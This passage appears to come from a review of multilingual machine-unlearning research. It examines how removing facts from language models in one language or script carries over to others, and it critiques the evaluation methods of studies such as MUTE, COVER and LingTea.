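The test for forgetting is TOFU's statistical comparison between the unlearned model and a retain-only model. Its *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both models' scores came from the same distribution. A model passes if *p* is above 0.1, meaning that the test found no clear difference. (The January study describes the comparison as one with the original model, but the original model itself scores below 10⁻¹⁴, which makes sense only if the reference is retain-only. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, a later paper by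 the same researchers, confirms this.)

A model that produces only noise should fail this test. For instance, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's general ability to zero, and the resulting model scored about 10⁻²². MUTE's models might well also fail a similar comparison.

But a *p*-value depends on the number of questions and doesn't measure how much a model has forgotten. Before any removal, Llama 3's *p*-value was 0.0013 when the forget set contained 1 per cent of the authors and about 10⁻²¹ when it contained 10 per cent. The model knew the authors in both cases, but the larger set made the difference easier to detect. Passing the test also doesn't show that the facts have left the weights.

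### The same language in two scripts

The shared-subspace experiment used examples in every language to find its target. A developer might have examples in only one, so Lizzo and Heck also ran UNLEARN on English examples alone. The table gives the *p*-values for the other languages they then tested, including Hindi in its native Devanagari script and in Latin letters, and Chinese in characters and in pinyin, its standard romanisation.

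| Tested in | Llama 3 | Llama 4 | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.315 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.204 | 0.248 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.293 | 0.263 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.095 | 0.149 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 0.040 | 0.085 | 0.040 |
| Chinese, pinyin | not tested | not tested | 0.153 |
| Chinese, characters | not tested | not tested | 0.046 |

Removal in English also worked in Spanish and Italian in all three models, but it missed the threshold for Hindi and Chinese in their native scripts. It missed by a fairly small margin, given that Llama 3 had scored about 10⁻¹⁶ in Devanagari before the removal. The other methods did much worse. For example, preference optimisation in English cut Llama 3's general ability in Spanish from 0.59 to 0.05, and the model still scored only about 10⁻¹⁸ on the forgetting test in Spanish.

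In Llama 3 and Aya 23, writing the Hindi questions in Latin letters changed the result from a fail to a pass. The language and the facts were the same, so the script must account for the difference. Poor translation probably didn't cause it, because human reviewers approved slightly more of the Devanagari examples than of the romanised ones (96.5 against 94.25 per cent). Lizzo and Heck conclude that part of the representation of a fact depends on script. Another possibility is that the removal is tied to the spelling of the authors' names, and carries over because romanised Hindi spells them much as English does.

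Removal in the other direction was weaker. After unlearning in Devanagari, Llama 3 passed in Devanagari but scored only 0.0017 in English. After unlearning in romanised Hindi, it passed in Devanagari (0.153), in romanised Hindi (0.187) and barely in English (0.112). Romanised Hindi, which shares its language with Devanagari Hindi and its script with English, seems to act as a bridge between them.

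Removing facts in English also did more damage to general ability in languages where it removed the facts less reliably. Llama 3's general ability fell by about 3 per cent in English and by about 31 per cent in Devanagari Hindi. Aya 23's ability in Chinese written in characters fell by nearly half.

Unlearning in several source languages helped. Llama 4 passed in Devanagari with a score of 0.123 after unlearning in all the other languages and scripts together, compared with 0.085 after unlearning in English alone. However, those other languages appear to have included romanised Hindi, so Hindi itself was not really held out. The gains were also less consistent than the study suggests. Aya 23 scored 0.165 in Spanish after joint unlearning, compared with 0.248 after English alone.

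Lizzo and Heck found that removal generally carried over better in newer models. The *p*-value for Devanagari after unlearning in English roughly doubled from Llama 3 to Llama 4 but still missed the threshold, while romanised Hindi went from passing to failing. The value for Chinese characters rose from about 10⁻¹¹ in Mixtral to 0.021 in the newer Magistral. They conclude that removal across languages depends on a model's multilingual ability as well as on the unlearning method. But Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters and their version of Llama 3 has 8 billion, so size may explain some of the change. Magistral also scored about 0.01 in English, Spanish and Italian before any removal, so it may not have learned the authors as thoroughly as the other models.

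### Choosing layers and a subspace together

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, combine the two approaches. They keep the subspace method but apply it only to layers where the matrix *T* is larger than average. Their measure for layer *l* is its share of the total size:

*E*(*l*) = ‖*T*(*l*)‖ / Σ ‖*T*(*j*)‖

With ten layers the average share is 0.1, so the method changes only the layers with at least that much.

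This improved most results slightly. After unlearning in English, Llama 3's *p*-value in Spanish rose from 0.197 to 0.218, and its general ability in Spanish rose from 0.51 to 0.53. The native scripts still failed. A version of the method with a faster way of finding the subspace scored 0.050 in Devanagari on Llama 3 and 0.047 in Chinese characters on Aya 23. (The paper's summary of its results shows a pass for "Hindi", but those figures are for romanised Hindi.)

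The effect was much larger when the researchers tried to remove a skill, arithmetic, from Llama-3-70B. Changing all the layers reduced accuracy only from 99.5 to 82.8 per cent, while changing just the selected layers reduced it to 20.1 per cent. Accuracy on a related set of mathematics problems stayed at about 48 per cent either way. The larger drop from changing fewer layers suggests that the changes in the other layers partly counteracted the removal.

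They interpret these results as evidence that knowledge is concentrated in certain layers. But a large *T* shows where new training on the forget set changes the weights most, which may not be where the model already held the facts. The better results still suggest that *T* is useful for choosing where to intervene.

### Late differences from early weights

MUTE's results seem to contradict Xiang and colleagues' finding that ordinary unlearning changes a model's states mainly in the later layers. If unlearning acts mainly in those layers, changing layer 30 of Llama should have worked.

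Li and colleagues chose which weights to change, whereas Xiang and colleagues let training change every weight and then measured where the states differed. Because layers add to a running state, a difference at one layer includes the effects of changes in earlier layers. Suppose, for example, that a 32-layer model loses the answer when its final state has shifted by more than 2.

| Weights changed | Shift after layer 9 | Shift after layer 16 | Final shift | Answer |
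|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, by 0.1 each | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 | Lost |
| Layer 30 only, by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Kept |
| Layer 9 only, by 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Lost |

In the first row, the states differ most in the late layers even though every layer changed by the same amount. In the second, changing only a late layer achieves nothing, because most of the shift came from other layers. In a real network, later layers also respond to the shift and may enlarge or reduce it. Still, a change to earlier weights can succeed even when the states differ most in the late layers.

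Li and colleagues instead explain the failure at layer 30 by saying that earlier layers have already retrieved the knowledge by then, so a late change can't erase it. That may be true, but a late change could still block the answer. If RMU had replaced the state at layer 30 with a random vector, the two remaining layers could hardly have produced the right answer. The unchanged scores suggest that training barely moved the state at that layer. The researchers report that the failure persisted when they varied the learning rate, the strength of the constraint and the number of training steps, so the cause is still unclear. Either way, the failure is weak evidence about where the model stores its knowledge of chemistry.

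### An experiment that would decide

To distinguish erasure from suppression, researchers would need two copies of the same model trained in several languages, one on both the forget set and the retain set, and the other on the retain set alone. They would then use MUTE or the shared subspace to remove the forget set from the first copy.

A simple test of MUTE would replace the changed layer with the same layer from the retain-only copy, which never learned the removed facts and so couldn't supply them. If the correct answers returned, other layers must have held the facts all along, and the change had only blocked them. The test would also need the same swap in the first copy before the removal, to check that the replacement layer works with the layers around it. If the answers disappeared after that swap, the original layer must have been necessary for them, although other layers might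 still hold part of the information needed.

The shared subspace can span many layers, so it needs a different test. The researchers could retrain the unlearned copy and the retain-only copy on half of the removed facts, in one language, then test both on the other half in every language. If the unlearned copy did no better than the retain-only copy in any language, that would be strong evidence of erasure. If it recovered the facts it wasn't retrained on in every language, the removal had mostly suppressed them. Recovery in Devanagari Hindi but not in Spanish would suggest that the model had kept some Hindi-specific representation of the facts.

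Neither team has run these tests. In their October paper, Lizzo and Heck say future benchmarks should include relearning attacks, and they accept that testing a model's answers cannot prove that a fact has been deleted. For the results to apply to a fact like the capital of Canada, the experiment would have to introduce its new facts early in training, in many languages and contexts, which would take far more compute than a round of fine-tuning.

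## How far removal in one language reaches the others in practice

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, found that unlearning in English barely reduced what BLOOM had memorised in other languages. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, planted fake news in Llama-3-8B and found that unlearning in English was not enough to remove it when the model had learned it in another language.

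In September 2026, Skow and colleagues extended such tests to 174 pairs of language and script. Chinese, for example, counts once in simplified and once in traditional characters. They used small models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In the main experiment, they trained each model on TOFU's fictitious authors in one language, then had it unlearn a tenth of them in the same language. Repeating this for each model with 27 languages and three unlearning methods gave 243 unlearned models.

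### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

The researchers use the residual access score, *R*, to measure the share of the access gained in training that survives unlearning. In the earlier example, the likelihood of the correct answer was 0.90 after training, 0.30 after unlearning and 0.10 in the retain-only model, so *R* was 0.25 and unlearning had removed 75 per cent of that access.

Comparing methods in this way is fair only if they cause equal forgetting in the source language. Otherwise, a method that wrecks the model would seem to spread forgetting to every language, and one that had barely started would seem to protect other knowledge. Skow and colleagues therefore stop each run at the first checkpoint where the model has lost 95 per cent of its access in the source language. With several source languages, the average loss must reach 95 per cent, and the loss in each language must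 be at least 90 per cent.

Learning a fact in one language raised the likelihood of the correct answer in that language by 0.82 on average. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. The 0.09 gain fits the finding by Xiang and colleagues that models often have difficulty wording an answer in a language other than the one in which they learned it. It may also understate how much of the learning carried over, because the score depends on one wording of the answer.

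The table shows how much of this access each method removed. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In the last two columns, both the question and the answer are in another language.

| Method | Source language | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
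|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |

All three methods removed nearly everything in the source language, but RMU reached 90 per cent removal in only 18 per cent of the other languages. In the worst language, the model kept about three-quarters of its access on average. A developer who tested only the source language would have seen no difference between the methods.

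A value above 100 per cent means over-suppression: the correct answer has become less likely than in a model that never learned the fact. In the example above, an unlearned likelihood of 0.05 would be a loss of 0.85 from a gain of 0.80, or about 106 per cent. GradDiff's 110.5 per cent therefore doesn't make it the best method. Small changes can also produce large percentages where the model had gained little. For example, a gain of 0.06 and a loss of 0.07 give 117 per cent. An average above 100 can also hide incomplete removal in some languages, because over-suppression in others offsets it.

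RMU reached further in the MUTE experiments, where it made models fail chemistry questions in all seven languages. This may be because those experiments used examples in three languages and seem to have trained the models well past the point where Skow and colleagues stop, since the models ended up scoring below chance.

Removed facts sometimes stayed most accessible in languages with plenty of training text. Among 70 models unlearned with RMU, access was highest in Russian in 27 models and in English in 10. Removal in another language can therefore leave a fact available in English. With SimNPO, the gaps were more scattered, and no language had the highest access in more than five models.

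### The same question in two scripts

The researchers made a model unlearn facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, with the answers in Devanagari. One of the test questions was which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. The likelihood of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to under 0.001 when the question was romanised, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari.

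Skow and colleagues ran 16 such experiments, covering two model families, two unlearning methods and unlearning in either script. Unlearning lowered the likelihood of the answer much more when the test questions were in the script used for unlearning than when they were in the other script. On average, the extra reduction was a factor of about 400 with SimNPO and nearly 4,000 with RMU.

After unlearning, the model failed the romanised Hindi question but still answered the Devanagari one. Both questions may still draw on a single store, but if they do, unlearning can't have erased the fact from it. The benchmark's language list includes Hindi only in Devanagari, so the model had probably never read these facts in Latin letters. If so, its answers to romanised questions came from what it learned in Devanagari, and unlearning stopped romanised questions from retrieving the fact without stopping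 Devanagari ones. A separate romanised copy is harder to explain if the model had no romanised text to learn it from. The result counts more against the prediction that one removal is enough than against a single store, because even with a single store, training on one form of a question may not change the stored fact.

The effect of unlearning can also vary with wording within English. After unlearning, the model assigned the correct answer a likelihood of 0.827 when the question began "Tell me the full name of the author", compared with 0.621 when the question was reordered. Some of what looks like separation between languages may therefore be sensitivity to wording. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* found less of this sensitivity when it scored models' written answers. Rephrasing the questions changed average scores on removed facts by between −3.7 and +1.6 points.

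The unlearning method matters too. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, removing a subspace of the weights with romanised Hindi examples did carry over to Devanagari. The October 2026 paper *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* repeats that study's values in its cross-lingual tables, so it is not independent evidence for the differences between scripts. For instance, both papers give Llama 3 a forgetting score of 0.0396 in Devanagari after unlearning in English. The later paper adds the argument that anyone who claims a model has forgotten something should report which ways of asking they tested, including paraphrases, translations and scripts.

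### Facts learned in one language or in six

In the main experiment, each model learned the facts in a single language. Skow and colleagues also trained nine models on the same facts in six languages each, which is closer to how a model learns a fact such as Canada's capital. They used three sets of languages: one with varied scripts, one with only Latin script, and one that included lower-resource languages such as Hausa and Nepali. They then used SimNPO to make the models unlearn the facts in one, two or three of the six languages, and tested the remaining languages.

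Unlearning in one language left far more of the facts accessible in the other five than in the main experiment. English was the most effective single language to unlearn in for eight of the nine models, yet this still left between 64 and 77 per cent of the access to the facts in the other languages. Averaged over the nine models and all source languages, about 82 per cent remained. By contrast, when the models had learned the facts in only one language, the same method removed about 82 per cent of the access in other languages.

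The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because the first covers many languages in which the models gained little access to the facts, and the training settings differed slightly. But the gap is large, and it supports the earlier concern that tests on facts learned in one language overstate how thorough removal is. One would also expect such a gap if learning a fact in six languages gives each language its own support for the answer. That support could be a separate copy of the fact or a separate, well-trained route to a shared copy, and one can't tell which from likelihoods alone.

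Using more source languages made removal more effective but also did more damage to the models. The table gives averages for the nine models. Another language model judged whether each answer they wrote fully disclosed a removed fact or was gibberish. The last column shows how far the likelihood of correct answers to retained questions fell.

| Languages used for unlearning | Full disclosure | Gibberish | Loss on retained facts |
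|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three of six | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

About one answer in seven still disclosed a fact in full, even after the models had unlearned the facts in every language they had learned them in. Unlearning in all six languages did no more harm to retained facts than unlearning in English alone, but it produced over five times as much gibberish in answers about the removed authors. A model trained without data on those authors would normally give a readable wrong answer.

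### What predicts where forgetting spreads

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, looked for properties of languages that could predict how far a removal reaches. They trained Aya-Expanse 8B on TOFU in ten languages, including English, French, Korean and Hebrew, and removed the facts about two authors using one language at a time. For every pair of languages, they divided the probability of the correct answers after unlearning by the probability before it, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

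They conclude that forgetting stays mostly in the source language. The pattern across language pairs was similar for all three unlearning methods, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 between methods. Forgetting tended to spread more between languages with similar syntax. The correlation between syntactic distance and the share of probability that survived was 0.35 to 0.40, compared with 0.22 to 0.30 for differences in sound inventories and 0.12 to 0.17 for other differences in phonology.

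Syntax is the best of the three predictors, but it accounts for only 12 to 16 per cent of the variation. The amount of text available in a language did not explain the pattern well either, contrary to what Lu and Koehn had suggested. The 90 language pairs come from only ten languages, so they are not independent observations.

Between some pairs of languages, unlearning had a stronger effect in one direction. Unlearning in English left a ratio of 0.38 in Russian, while unlearning in Russian left 0.20 in English. Unlearning in Farsi reduced the ratio in Arabic to 0.31, but unlearning in Arabic had little effect in Farsi. Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning in a weaker language could carry over to stronger ones.

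These ratios don't account for what a retain-only model would score. If a model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.80 after training and a retain-only model gave it 0.20, complete removal would leave a ratio of 0.25. The English ratio of 0.20 could then mean that unlearning removed too much. Farashah and colleagues also trained for a fixed number of passes instead of stopping at the same level of forgetting in each language, so unlearning in one language may seem to reach further into the others simply because it did more damage.

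Their example of an author's literary prize suggests that this sometimes happened. After unlearning in English, the model invented a different prize when asked in English but still named the correct one, the Prix Goncourt, when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it failed in both languages. Its French answer just repeated a garbled version of the author's name, and its English answer was a prize named after a similarly garbled version. Unlearning in French did affect more languages, but part of that effect seems to have been damage to the model.

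Removing stereotypes in one language had a wider effect across languages than removing facts did. Farashah and colleagues trained the same model in English to choose "Unknown" over a stereotyped answer in multiple-choice questions, and stereotyped answers became much less common in all ten languages. A general habit of choosing "Unknown" may transfer more easily than the loss of one author's biography. The training also seems to have changed how the model answers more than it removed what the model had learned.

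### Choosing the source languages

Skow and colleagues' method for choosing source languages, COVER, predicts reach from a model's internal states instead of from grammar. It uses harmless questions from the retain set, so it doesn't need the facts to be removed in every language. For each question and each pair of languages, it calculates a margin:

margin = similarity to the question's translation − similarity to the closest other question in that language

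Suppose an English question has a similarity, averaged over all layers, of 0.85 to its Hindi translation and 0.80 to the most similar unrelated Hindi question. The margin is the difference, 0.05. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the subtraction accounts for similarity unrelated to meaning.

A simple version of the method scores each held-out language by the margin of its best source language, then chooses the set of sources with the highest average score. COVER combines this average with other measures, such as the margin of the worst-covered language, and uses earlier unlearning runs to learn how much weight to give each measure.

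In tests on new groups of TOFU authors, the three languages COVER chose left 7.8 to 27.3 per cent less residual access in the other three than the average choice did. At best, residual access was about 29 per cent of the original, compared with 39 per cent for the average choice. At worst, it was about 45 per cent, compared with 49. For Aya and Qwen, COVER chose the same languages as the simple version, so similarity between states was enough. In one of the two Llama tests, reusing the languages that had worked best on an earlier request reduced access by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for COVER.

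The gains were smaller when Skow and colleagues removed real news articles with human translations into eight languages. COVER reduced residual access by 6.1 per cent in Aya and 2.6 per cent in Qwen when the prompt was the beginning of an article, and by 2.0 and 0.9 per cent when it came from the middle.

The best individual languages did not always make the best set. In one round of tests with varied scripts, Japanese was the worst single source for both Aya and Qwen, but the best set of three for both was Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The worst set was English, Spanish and Chinese, although English was the best single source. Several strong sources may cause forgetting in the same other languages. But the score covers only languages left out of the set, so including Japanese also removes a possibly difficult language from the test. This helps a developer, who has one less gap to worry about,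 but it doesn't show that forgetting spreads further.

The language in which the model learned a fact may matter more than any of these measures. In Lu and Koehn's experiments, when the model had learned fake news in English, unlearning in English removed 94 per cent of the fake answers in any language. When it had learned the news in another language, unlearning in English removed 90 per cent of the fake answers to English questions, but removal stalled at 55 per cent for questions in the language of the news. Unlearning in that language removed 97 per cent of the fake answers in it but raised the number in English by 11 per cent. Unlearning in both languages together removed nearly all the fake answers in every language tested.

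When Lu and Koehn unlearned in 20 languages that had played no part in the original training, fake answers rose by 30 per cent in English and by 117 per cent in low-resource languages. They think the training pushed the information into other languages, although they did not look inside the model. For an invented story, a developer can find out which languages the information came from and unlearn in those. Text about Canada's capital exists in so many languages that choosing them by source gives little guidance.

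The training objective can also extend the reach of a removal. Choi and colleagues' method, LingTea, changes how a model preserves the retain set. For each retained text, it combines two goals:

retention loss = κ × difference from the original model + (1 − κ) × ordinary training loss

Here κ is the original model's average confidence in the text. If κ is 0.8 for an English sentence, the new model learns mostly by imitating the original. If κ is 0.3 for the Urdu translation, the new model learns mostly from the sentence itself, because the original model's predictions in Urdu are unreliable.

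In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared LingTea with three general methods on Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models learned and unlearned invented profiles in four languages, then answered questions in four others. One version of the experiment used Latin-script languages for training, and the other used languages with different scripts. The researchers tuned every method to keep at least 90 per cent of the fully trained model's score on retained facts. They therefore compared forgetting at similar retention, whereas Skow and colleagues compare other effects at equal forgetting.

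In the held-out languages, LingTea gave the correct answers the lowest probability in 10 of 12 comparisons and produced the fewest correct answers in 11. Its lead was smaller in the training languages, where it came first in 8 of 12 on both measures. The models had never read the facts in the held-out languages, so LingTea's wider lead there is little evidence of how well it would remove a fact from a language in which a model had also read it. Hwang and colleagues also found that unlearning can make models mix languages within an answer, which makes it harder to judge whether a fact has been removed.

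### When removal should stay in one language

All these studies treat wider forgetting as better. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, also from September 2026, adds the opposite requirement, that a fact should disappear in one language but remain in the others. Its benchmark tests both goals in ten languages with 800 pairs of similar facts, one to remove and one to keep. A fact about Hurricane Helene might be paired with one about Hurricane Milton. All the topics date from after the test model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was released, so it had probably not seen them before the researchers taught it the facts in all ten languages.

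The table shows results for the first goal, removal everywhere, after unlearning in one language at a time. It gives average word overlap with the correct answer for four of the six methods tested. SimNPO was developed from NPO.

| Model | Removed facts, source language | Removed facts, other languages | Kept facts, source language | Kept facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
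| Trained without the removed facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| GradDiff | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

In languages other than the source language, all six methods average below 0.21, the score of a model trained without the facts, so on average they remove too much. The paper describes removal in these languages as incomplete because scores there are higher than in the source language. Removal does fall short for particular language pairs. After GradDiff unlearning in Bengali, the score in English was still 0.519, while unlearning in English left a score of only 0.009 in Bengali.

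The last column helps explain why forgetting spread so widely here when Farashah and colleagues found it mostly confined to one language. NPO and SimNPO preserved the matched facts well in the source language, where the retain examples protected them, but scores for those facts in other languages fell by nearly half. Much of the apparent forgetting in those languages must therefore be a more general loss. Some of it was specific to the removed facts, which scored 0.16 after SimNPO, compared with 0.43 for the matched facts.

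For the second goal, the same spread is a failure. The score for facts that should have stayed available in other languages was 0.81 before unlearning and at most 0.18 afterwards. None of the methods limited the removal to one language, but they were not designed to. They used source-language examples of what to forget and what to keep, and nothing specified that the forgotten facts should remain available in other languages.

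There is no retain-only model for the goal of removing facts in one language while keeping them in the other nine, because a model that learned the facts in only those nine might still be able to produce some of them in the tenth. The benchmark therefore treats removal in one language as a test of control, not as evidence that the knowledge is deleted. If all ten languages share one store, erasing a fact from it would remove the fact in every language, so only blocking the answer or access to the store could meet this goal.
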